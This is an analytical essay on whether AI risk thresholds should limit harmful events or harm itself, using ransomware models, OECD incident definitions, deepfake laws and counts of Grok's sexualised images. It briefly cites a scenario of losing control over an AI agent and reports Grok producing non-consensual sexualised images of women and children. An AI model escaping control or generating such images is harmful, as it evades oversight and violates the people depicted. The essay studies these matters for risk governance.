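# Defining AI risk thresholds by harmful events or by the harm itself

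## Risk thresholds and where events fit in

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much risk an activity may carry before someone has to stop it or make it safer. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have set such limits for decades, but the idea is recent in artificial intelligence. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They remained free to define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

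Anyone who writes a risk threshold has to decide what must not happen too often. They can count harm, such as deaths, injuries or financial losses, or they can count events that may lead to harm, such as a successful cyberattack or a terrorist group getting hold of a biological weapon. The choice affects how well people can check whether a company is within the limit and how they could justify the limit.

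### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

In safety engineering, risk means the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. A statement of risk therefore includes both a probability and a severity, and so does a limit on risk.

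*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest account of such limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In its example of a risk threshold, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The threshold combines the severity of the harm (X) with the increase in its likelihood (Y).

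That rule pairs one likelihood with one severity, but a regulator can also set a series of pairs. The Dutch nuclear authority allows an accident with 10 deaths a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and one with 100 deaths 1 in 10 million. An accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely because the authority is especially averse to large accidents.

Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they require extra safety measures. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. That description includes no probability or death toll. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found that developers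 still usually used capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

A compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used to train a model, is cruder. The EU AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and places more duties on its provider. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and never to decide whether to release a model.

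The Frontier Model Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds. For these, a developer names a set of intolerable outcomes and the misuse scenarios that could produce them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The threshold can limit either an event or harm, depending on how the developer words the outcome.

### From model ability to harm

These thresholds apply to different points along one causal chain. A model has some ability, someone attempts to misuse it, and the attempt succeeds, which is the event. People may then suffer harm.

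Ziosi and colleagues sketch such a chain for ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Criminal groups with moderate resources use AI to collect the email addresses of small and medium-sized firms, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. AI reduces the time and expertise each step takes, so the groups attack more often and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money.

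To put numbers on a chain like this, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break it into four quantities: how many actors carry out this type of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. With invented figures, the sum looks like this:

50 groups × 20 attempts a year × 5% success × $2 million = $100 million a year

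The first three numbers give the frequency of the event, 50 successful attacks a year. The fourth converts that frequency into expected harm, which is an event's frequency multiplied by the average harm it causes.

A regulator or a company could place a limit at any link:

| Link in the chain | Ransomware example | A limit at that link |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | The model writes working malware for an unskilled user | Extra safeguards before release once a model can do this |
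| Attempt | Criminals launch attacks with the model's help | At most 1,200 attempts a year |
| Successful event | Attackers lock a firm's files | At most 60 successful attacks a year |
| Harm | Firms lose money | At most $120 million of damage a year |

The top row is a capability threshold. The middle two rows are event thresholds, which limit how likely or frequent a potentially harmful event may be. The bottom row is a harm threshold, which expresses severity as an amount of loss that matters in itself, called intrinsic harm in this literature.

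The last two rows express the same cyber threshold in two ways, as 60 attacks and as $120 million of damage. They are equivalent only when the average attack does $2 million of damage. If criminals move on to larger firms and the average loss rises to $4 million, 55 attacks would stay within the event threshold but do $220 million of damage, nearly twice what the harm threshold allows.

Real estimates cover a range of values. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a range for each quantity, then run thousands of simulated draws from those ranges to get a spread of possible yearly losses. An analyst can use that spread to make claims such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". A harm threshold can take the same form, by limiting the probability of very large annual damage.

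Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams, which Touzet and colleagues recommend for AI, to show a central "critical event" with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In their example, the critical event is the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent. Measures that prevent the event go on the left, and measures that soften its effects, such as a planned shutdown protocol, go on the right. An event threshold limits how often the central event happens. A harm threshold also takes in the right side of the diagram, so a better shutdown protocol would help a company meet a harm threshold but not an event threshold.

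Other industries set risk thresholds for both events and harm. Under US aviation rules, "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This threshold applies to an event and doesn't specify a number of deaths. The UK nuclear regulator sets thresholds for harm, calling a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues cite both rules as examples of risk thresholds without remarking on the difference.

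### Two claims in a footnote

Koessler and colleagues do recognise the difference elsewhere. They write that severity scales usually measure the size of some harm, such as fatalities, injuries or economic damage, but can also refer to potentially harmful events. Their three examples are a successful cyberattack, the acquisition of a biological weapon, and the creation of a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic image, recording or video). The category is less clear than these examples suggest, since a phrase like "an attack that kills more than 50 people" describes both an event and a harm.

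In a footnote, the paper limits itself to events that are intrinsic harms "for simplicity". It adds that the likelihood of a potentially harmful event will usually be easier to estimate than the likelihood of an intrinsic harm, but that deciding where to set the threshold, already complicated for an intrinsic harm, is even more complicated for a potentially harmful event.

The first claim, about measurement, is qualified by "usually", but the second, about a value judgement, has no qualifier. Together they imply that a company or regulator that defines its threshold by events instead of harm can estimate the relevant number better but will find the limit harder to defend.

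Neither claim comes with an argument. For the second, the footnote refers to a later section on choosing the acceptable level of risk, which discusses thresholds in general. It covers how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safety measures, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. This explains why setting a level is hard, but not why setting one for events should be even harder. We therefore have to reconstruct the arguments, which may hold for some events but not others.

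The paper does not keep strictly to harms either. Koessler and colleagues illustrate the risk a company accepts when it deploys a system with a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone with bad intentions obtains a biological weapon. Obtaining the weapon is an event, and the example doesn't specify how many people, if any, would die. It is natural to describe risks as events when nobody can quantify the harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) even recommends something similar as a stopgap. For now, developers may describe severity as a scenario and attach a numerical probability, but in the long term they should state the product of probability and severity.

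### Marginal risk and the baseline

In the ransomware example, criminals carried out 50 successful attacks a year before any AI helped them, and a developer can hardly be held responsible for those. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer thresholds based on marginal risk, which is the risk the AI system adds to a baseline without it. If AI raises the attempts per group from 20 to 30 and the success rate from 5% to 6%, the groups carry out 90 successful attacks a year. The marginal risk is 40 attacks a year, or $80 million at the old average loss. Where the danger would not exist without AI, as with a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

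The increase has to be an absolute amount. The same authors point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the focus on marginal risk generally sensible. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than total risk. But it requires a baseline, and companies use several. They may compare a new model with what people can do unaided, with the state of the world in some earlier year, with their own previous model, or with the models their competitors sell. Some companies' rules let them relax their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

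The choice of baseline can decide whether a model stays within a threshold. Suppose there are 50 successful attacks a year, and a rule allows each new model to add up to 10 over the model before it. If each of ten successive models adds 5, every release follows the rule, but attacks double to 100 a year. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing new models only with existing ones for the same reason. A fixed "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, avoids the problem. But according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

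A limit of 20 extra attacks and a limit of $40 million in extra damage both need a baseline, and both shift if the baseline changes. None of this therefore favours defining thresholds by events or by harms.

### Deciding directly, or setting capability thresholds

A risk threshold can be used in two ways. The direct way is to apply it to a particular decision. For example, a company estimates the risk of releasing a model and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. Other industries mostly use risk thresholds this way.

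A company can use the risk threshold indirectly, to help set a capability threshold. It first fixes the risk it will accept, say $40 million of extra ransomware damage a year. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the damage would exceed that figure without precautions. If that level is being able to write working malware for an unskilled user, that ability becomes the capability threshold. Staff then test for the ability, which is easier than estimating the damage afresh for every release. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use broad safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements.

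Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect use of risk thresholds and allow the direct use as a supplement. In both, they want the threshold to inform the decision without determining it, mainly because estimates of AI risk are poor. There are few past incidents, so estimators rely on risk models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare disasters. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. And a company that wants to release an AI model has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, which is easy when the method leaves so much room for judgement.

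"Inform" could mean that a company must notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, when it crosses the threshold, with no automatic ban. It could also mean that a company keeps a capability threshold that risk estimates suggest is too lax, because it has good reason to distrust the estimates or because the capability brings large benefits. This advice is provisional, and risk thresholds would have more weight in the decision if risk estimates improved.

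Because of that condition, the first claim in the footnote matters in practice. If the frequency of successful attacks is easier to estimate than the damage they do, an event threshold might deserve more weight than a harm threshold in a release decision today, though Koessler and colleagues do not draw this inference. The second claim is a reason to give an event threshold less weight, because the company would be comparing a better estimate with a limit that is harder to justify.

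## What counts as a potentially harmful event

Koessler and colleagues give three examples of potentially harmful events but do not define the term. A definition that fits all three is an event that makes intrinsic harm more likely but not certain, and that an observer can recognise without knowing whether anyone was harmed.

A model's ability to write malware is not a potentially harmful event, because an ability is a standing condition and doesn't happen at a particular time. "An attack that kills more than 50 people" isn't one either, because someone has to count the deaths to know whether it happened. It is a harm-defined event, meaning a yes-or-no event specified by its harm. "More likely" is the vague part of the definition. Buying a laptop makes cybercrime very slightly more likely, and nobody would set a limit on that, but there is no obvious point at which an event is linked closely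 enough to harm to justify a limit.

### Where harm begins

Philosophers call something intrinsically bad if it is bad in itself, and instrumentally bad if it is bad because of what it leads to. Pain is the usual example of something intrinsically bad. Losing money is usually instrumentally bad, because money matters for what people can do with it. Economic damage is therefore an intrinsic harm only in a loose sense. A theft of $2 million from a large bank may barely affect anyone's life, while the same theft from a hospital may delay operations.

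Risk analysts have practical reasons to count money anyway. It puts thousands of small, varied losses on one scale, and nobody could trace each lost dollar to the holiday or new employee it would have paid for. In a risk threshold, calling a harm "intrinsic" means roughly that the analyst traces its consequences no further, so $120 million in damage counts as $120 million whatever the victims would have done with the money.

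Where to draw the line between an event and a harm is partly a choice. An analyst can treat a power cut as an event that may lead to deaths in hospitals and losses in factories, or as a harm in itself, on the grounds that people without electricity can't live normally.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drafted definitions for governments that want to collect reports of AI failures. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. They list four kinds of harm:

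- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, to communities or to the environment

The term "AI hazard" covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. It includes near misses, which are events that could have led to an incident but didn't.

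The OECD classifies cases as hazards or incidents by how they turned out, so the two categories do not correspond to potentially harmful events and harms. Suppose criminals use AI to break into two hospitals in the same way. One hospital loses its patient records, so that break-in is an incident. Staff at the other stop the intruders in time, so that break-in is a hazard. An event threshold on break-ins would count both.

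Hazards are also a broader category than events. They include features of a system's design, training and operating context, and a feature such as a design flaw has no annual frequency. The OECD defines harm broadly too, to include a power cut that disrupts critical infrastructure and a violation of someone's rights, even if that person loses no money and suffers no injury.

These definitions classify cases but set no limit on how many are acceptable. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what makes an incident serious. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for when an incident should be handled beyond the national level.

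Anyone enforcing an event threshold would need reports of events that did no damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists how far a risk has materialised as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, so a regulator can decide whether to collect near misses. The OECD's own monitor of incidents and hazards finds them in the news, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). It would therefore rarely include a break-in that security staff quietly stopped.

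### Two differences between events and harms

Events differ from amounts of harm in two ways that are easy to run together. They usually come earlier in the causal chain, and they either happen or don't, whereas harm comes in amounts. But some yes-or-no outcomes come late in the chain, and some early ones come in amounts. An attack on a hospital gives an example of each combination:

| Position in the chain | Form | Example | Possible limit |
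|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes-or-no | Attackers enter the hospital's network | At most a 5% chance a year |
| Early | Graded | Attackers control some number of its computers | At most 20 computers a year on average |
| Late | Yes-or-no | One incident kills more than 50 people | At most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year |
| Late | Graded | Some number of patients die | At most 0.01 deaths a year on average |

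Koessler and colleagues' claim that events are easier to estimate than harm could rest on either of two differences. There are fewer causal steps to estimate if the event comes before the harm, and the statistics are simpler for something that either happens or doesn't. A limit on incidents that kill more than 50 people has only the second advantage, because estimating their likelihood still requires tracing the whole chain from the model to the deaths.

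Whether an acceptable level is harder to choose for events, as the other claim holds, depends mainly on how close the event is to the harm. To set a limit on break-ins, a regulator needs to know what harm break-ins lead to, whereas a limit on incidents that kill more than 50 people already includes the harm. Being yes-or-no therefore doesn't by itself make a threshold hard to justify.

The yes-or-no form discards information. Suppose a rule allows no incident with more than 50 deaths. One incident that kills 60 people breaks the rule, but ten incidents that kill 45 each do not, even though 450 people die. The rule also treats 60 deaths and 60,000 deaths alike. A regulator can reduce this problem by adding cut-offs, say at 500 and 5,000 deaths, and each addition makes the rule more like a graded harm threshold.

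### Counting events

Suppose attackers get into a firm's network, but security staff lock them out before they can copy or encrypt anything. This counts as one event if a "successful cyberattack" means gaining access, but not if it means achieving the attackers' aim, as in the earlier ransomware example, where success meant locking a firm's files.

Both definitions are reasonable, but a regulator can't use the same number for both. If firms stop nine in ten break-ins, a limit of 60 successful ransomware attacks is equivalent to a limit of 600 break-ins. If firms later stop only eight in ten, those 600 break-ins lead to 120 successful attacks. An advantage of counting break-ins is that the count rises when a model helps criminals get in, even if firms still stop them before they complete an attack. A stopped break-in also does some harm, because the firm has to pay people to investigate it.

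A terrorist group that obtains a biological weapon but never uses it fits the definition of a potentially harmful event more clearly, because the acquisition occurred and nobody died. The difficulty is timing, since the group could use the weapon in any later year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI risk thresholds could cover harm within 12 months, to match the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside that period. An event threshold would at least count the acquisition in the year it happened, however long the group waited to use the weapon.

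Some philosophers would object that this case already involves harm. They think exposing people to a risk harms them even if the risk never materialises, and people within the group's reach now face a greater danger of death. A harm threshold based on this view would have to avoid counting the same danger twice, once as exposure and once as expected deaths.

Suppose criminals slip malicious code into a software update, and it locks the files of 1,000 firms. This could count as one event or 1,000. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows a single incident to have many parts. Perset and Aranda use it partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one, but they give no rule for where one series ends and another begins. If the limit is 60 successful attacks a year, counting one event leaves the total well below it, while counting 1,000 puts the total at more than 16 times the limit.

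A limit on total damage avoids this problem. If 1,000 firms lose $2 million each, the damage is $2 billion whether an analyst records one event or 1,000. But a limit on harm from a single incident has the same problem as an event threshold. If terrorists release a pathogen in two cities a week apart and kill 30 people in each, they exceed a limit of 50 deaths per incident only if the two releases count as one incident.

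Counting by victim also misses something, which is how many firms are hit at once. Suppose criminals in one country attack 100 firms separately every year, while another country has a one in ten chance each year of a campaign that hits 1,000 firms. Both average 100 victims a year, but a campaign in the second country could overwhelm the specialists who help firms recover. A regulator concerned about this could limit both the average number of victims and the probability of any campaign with more than 500 victims.

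The choice of unit also affects how many events an analyst attributes to AI. Koessler and colleagues say that a threshold needs a rule about causation, which should at least require that the harm would not have occurred without the model. Suppose a criminal campaign would have hit 400 firms without the model but hit 1,000 with it. The model caused 600 extra events if each firm attacked counts as an event, but none if the whole campaign counts as one, because the campaign would have happened anyway.

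### Does making a deepfake harm anyone?

Deepfakes are the hardest of the three examples to classify. A comedian's fake presidential speech may harm nobody if every viewer recognises it as satire. A fraudster may use the same software to clone a finance director's voice, planning to phone her staff and ask for a transfer. The clone hasn't harmed anyone yet, and the loss depends on whether an employee believes the call. The total number of deepfakes is therefore a poor measure of harm.

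Many people think that making a sexual image of someone without their consent wrongs that person, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. If they are right, making the image is itself bad, not just an event that may lead to something bad.

One argument for their view compares someone who makes a private deepfake to a voyeur. A landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bathroom, watches the recordings alone and then destroys them. She never finds out, and her life goes on as before, yet most people think he has wronged her. So it seems possible to wrong someone sexually without distressing her or exposing her to others. The deepfake's maker may do the same, since he uses a woman's likeness for sex in a way she never agreed to.

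Sceptics reply that the landlord saw the tenant's real body, whereas an AI model generates the body in a deepfake. They think the image is more like a sexual fantasy. Few people believe that someone wrongs a colleague by fantasising about her, or by drawing a crude sketch and throwing it away. Sceptics ask what makes a deepfake that only its maker ever sees worse than the fantasy.

A good reason to discourage people from making such images is that they last, and someone may find one, mistake it for a photograph and send it on. This reason treats the images as potentially harmful events, and it doesn't apply to an image that the maker deletes at once.

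Others answer that people should be able to decide who may make realistic sexual depictions of them, much as they should be able to decide who may touch them. On this view, a fantasy is different because it produces nothing that could be mistaken for a record of the person. A sceptic may still doubt that realism matters so much when nobody else sees the depiction.

One can also object to the practice as a whole. If large numbers of men make these images, mostly of women, then women have reason to take their photographs offline or stay out of public life. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the EU's new ban through the European Parliament, made a similar point in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. He said that nudification apps overwhelmingly affect women and exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify them. This argument supports a limit on how many images people make,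 but it doesn't establish how much harm any single private image does.

Part of the dispute is about what harm is. An image that nobody discovers does no harm if people are harmed only by what they experience or by losses they could notice. It may do harm if a person's interests can suffer without her knowledge, as many would say of someone whose friends secretly mock him. A third view is that the maker of the image wrongs the person it depicts without harming her, as a stranger would by walking through her empty house and leaving no trace.

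Someone who holds that last view should find a harm threshold inadequate if it counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses, because a model could produce any number of private images without adding to the count. The OECD's definition fits that view better because it includes rights violations among harms. An image that violates someone's rights is therefore an AI incident even if that person never learns of it.

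### Laws on making and sharing

Laws on intimate deepfakes differ on whether the offence is making the image or sharing it. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It doesn't punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it private. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

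The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain AI systems from 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's free, specific, informed and unambiguous consent. The ban applies even if nobody shares the result.

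The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the rule by selling a system for this purpose, or selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent that use. The regulation's examples of such measures include training a model to refuse and filtering its output, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

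The rules are less clear for a private individual who makes one image at home. UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes* lists individuals among those bound by the rules. But the version of the AI Act that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published in January, before the amendment, exempted people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the duties of deployers (the Act's term for those who use a system). If the exemption still applies, EU law bans the tool but leaves the private user to national criminal law. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

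Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped design the ban in the European Parliament, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. Such a ban applies early in the causal chain, before anyone has made an image. The American law applies only at publication, by which time an image may already have spread.

UA.News reports that the EU also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, even when nobody used a real photograph to make it. Such material may not depict a real person, in which case the argument about wronging the person depicted doesn't apply. Supporters of the ban then need another reason, such as that the material feeds demand for the abuse of real children.

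### Counting sexual deepfakes

The largest recent counts come from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

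The newspaper got the total from a company that collects posts on X. It ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find images of women and another to classify those as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41% of the total, or at least 1.8 million images.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

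With a sample that large, chance alone would shift CCDH's total by only about 30,000 images either way. The two estimates differ by more than a million mostly because they counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and it classed an image as sexual if someone appeared in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk had encouraged the trend by sharing a Grok image of himself in a bikini. An image like that would meet CCDH's criteria even though he was evidently happy with it.

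Neither method could establish whether the people shown had consented, or whether they were all real, so CCDH's figure of three million is not a count of deepfakes made without consent. It isn't a count of breaches of the EU's new standard either, because a picture of someone in a bikini may not show "intimate parts".

Direct counts of non-consensual images have been much smaller. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found roughly one a minute in the stream of images it observed on 31 December. CCDH's figure works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and covered a single day near the start of the surge. But a regulator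 who set a limit of ten images a minute would find that Grok had exceeded it using CCDH's figure and stayed within it using Copyleaks's.

All these figures cover images that Grok posted on X, where generating an image also published it. X restricted the public account in January, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Outside researchers can't see those images. They may struggle to study even the public ones, since Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching the problem.

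On the message board 4chan, researchers can separate attempts from successes because people ask strangers to make the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) used software to detect 16,876 such requests and found matching replies to 3,814 of them, or 22.6%. The number of events is therefore about 17,000 if every request counts, or about 4,000 if only requests with a matching reply count.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared posts on 4chan's adult request board with a synthetic control, a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Posts rose above that estimate after the Act passed, then returned to their earlier trend around 19 May. The researchers labelled 1,000 opening posts by hand and found that 86.1% asked for sexual images made without consent. They read only the text, so they may have missed requests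 that were clear only from a picture. Counting only published images would not have shown the rise in requests after the Act passed.

### What a limit on deepfake creation would specify

Anyone setting a threshold on "deepfake creation" would have to specify which deepfakes it covers. Satire, voice-cloning fraud and non-consensual sexual images lead to such different outcomes that one total for all of them would be almost meaningless. If each type had its own limit, each limit would also have to be stricter than a combined one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, where regulators replaced three limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast, with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three.

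The EU's wording is a reasonable starting point for sexual images because it requires a realistic depiction, an identifiable person and the absence of consent, but each condition excludes some images. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate cited by ComplexDiscovery, objects that requiring an identifiable person makes victims harder to protect. Companies can also follow the letter of a definition while still allowing similar images. After X banned edits that put real people in bikinis, Grok largely ignored such requests but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

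Consent is the hardest condition to check, because it isn't visible in the image. A company could treat every sexual edit of an uploaded photograph as non-consensual unless the person depicted has confirmed that they consented. This rule would wrongly count some images that people made of themselves, but staff could apply it to millions of images.

The threshold also needs a unit. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos before it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 per person, according to Conger and colleagues. The number of people may matter more than the number of videos if the wrong is violating someone's control over her likeness, but every video adds to the danger if the wrong is what viewers later do with it.

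When use is growing, a limit on the share of images that are non-consensual and sexual would be much weaker than a limit on their number. A 1% limit would have allowed Grok to make about 3,100 of these images in the nine days before the surge and about 44,000 in the nine days after it began.

A usable threshold might read, "In any month, users must not obtain more than N realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, whether or not anyone shares the images." The company would have to estimate this number from a random sample of use, including private use, and let an outside auditor check how it classified the images.

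Someone who thinks each such image is a serious wrong may want N to be zero. No provider of a general image generator could guarantee that, and the EU's requirement of reasonable safety measures can be met without it. Someone who objects only to what happens after an image spreads would need to know how many private images leak and what their victims then suffer, and none of these counts measures either.

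## Why the likelihood of an event is easier to estimate

Koessler and colleagues say that potentially harmful events are usually easier to estimate than intrinsic harm. Three premises can support this claim. First, estimating harm requires estimating the event and then how bad it would be. Second, a yes-or-no outcome is less sensitive to error than an amount of loss. Third, events give estimators feedback, which lets them correct their mistakes. The premises are independent, and they don't all favour the same kind of event.

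### Harm takes an extra step

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much damage ransomware will do next year. She has to estimate how many attacks will succeed, then what losses a successful attack could cause and how probable each loss is. If she only wants to know the number of successful attacks, she can stop after the first estimate.

The same is true when harm is a yes-or-no matter. Touzet and colleagues quote this formula from another method for assessing AI risk:

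P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The first two factors give the probability of the event. Any error in them carries over to the probability of harm, and the last factor adds its own error.

Say the analyst's best guess is 50 attacks, and she is confident that this is right within a factor of 3, so between 17 and 150. Her best guess for the average loss is $2 million, but she trusts it only within a factor of 10, so between $200,000 and $20 million. Expected harm is then $100 million. If the two errors are independent, she knows that figure within a factor of about 13 (using logarithms to base 10):

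√((log 3)² + (log 10)²) = √(0.48² + 1²) ≈ 1.11, and 10^1.11 ≈ 13

The damage could range from about $8 million to $1.3 billion. The combined error factor is less than 3 × 10 = 30 because the estimator is unlikely to be badly wrong about both numbers in the same direction.

If a regulator allows 200 attacks a year, she can be confident that the real number will be lower, but she can't be confident at all that the damage will stay below $400 million, which is the same limit at $2 million per attack.

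The errors may not be independent, though. An expert who overrates criminals' skill will probably overestimate both how often they succeed and how much they take, so the damage estimate could be off by the full factor of 30. Errors can also cancel. Suppose there are 10 large attacks that cost $9 million each and 40 small ones that cost $250,000 each. An analyst who learns only about the large ones will estimate 10 attacks instead of 50 and an average loss of $9 million instead of $2 million. Both figures are off by a factor of more than four, but her total of $90 million is only 10% below the true $100 million, because the attacks she missed were small.

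### When people record the harm directly

This example points to a more general objection, that analysts can sometimes estimate a harm without estimating the events that cause it. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of death at 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. Analysts can calculate figures like these by dividing annual deaths by population, without estimating how many floods there were or how many people an average flood kills.

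Harm is easier to estimate than the event when authorities register nearly every death but many events go undetected. During the Covid pandemic, statisticians could estimate the death toll by comparing total deaths with those of a normal year, but most infections in the early months went undetected.

Computer break-ins may be similar. Suppose firms report 1,000 break-ins a year, and experts think firms notice between one in two and one in twenty. The true number is then between 2,000 and 20,000. A bank may know exactly how much money thieves took from its accounts, even if it never finds out how many times intruders entered its network.

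Defenders of the premise can reply that a record of harm rarely includes the event that led to it. If ransomware shuts a hospital's emergency department and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital, the death certificate will probably list a heart attack as the cause. No one can connect the death to the attack, let alone to an AI model, without knowing about the attack.

Records also only cover the past, so a company deciding whether to release a model cannot look up how much harm the model will do. It has to work forwards along the causal chain instead. The objection is therefore good when a government monitors a common kind of harm from year to year, but much weaker when a developer forecasts the effects of a new model, which is the use Koessler and colleagues have in mind.

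### Yes-or-no outcomes and heavy-tailed losses

The second premise is statistical. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) contrasts forecasts of whether something will happen with estimates of losses that have no clear upper limit, such as war casualties or earthquake damage. Taleb says that an error in the analyst's model has little effect on a yes-or-no forecast but can badly distort an expected loss.

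The difference is largest when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the average depends largely on a few extreme cases. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss, L, and a tail index, α, which is lower when extreme losses are more common. For α above 1:

P(loss > x) = (L / x)^α

average loss = L × α / (α − 1)

Taleb uses an index of 1.15 in one of his illustrations. If the minimum loss from a ransomware attack is $260,000, that index gives the $2 million average from the earlier example. The table compares this index with one of 1.05.

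| | Index 1.15 | Index 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack costs over ten times the minimum ($2.6 million) | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Loss from a typical (median) attack | $475,000 | $503,000 |
| Average loss, as a multiple of the minimum | 7.7 | 21 |
| Average loss in dollars | $2.0 million | $5.5 million |
| Expected damage from 50 attacks | $100 million | $273 million |

An analyst who picks the wrong one of these two indices will be slightly off on how many attacks cost more than $2.6 million, but off by a factor of nearly three on the damage. If the index fell further, to 1, an attack would have a 10% chance of costing more than $2.6 million, but the average loss would be infinite. The number of attacks, 50, doesn't depend on the index.

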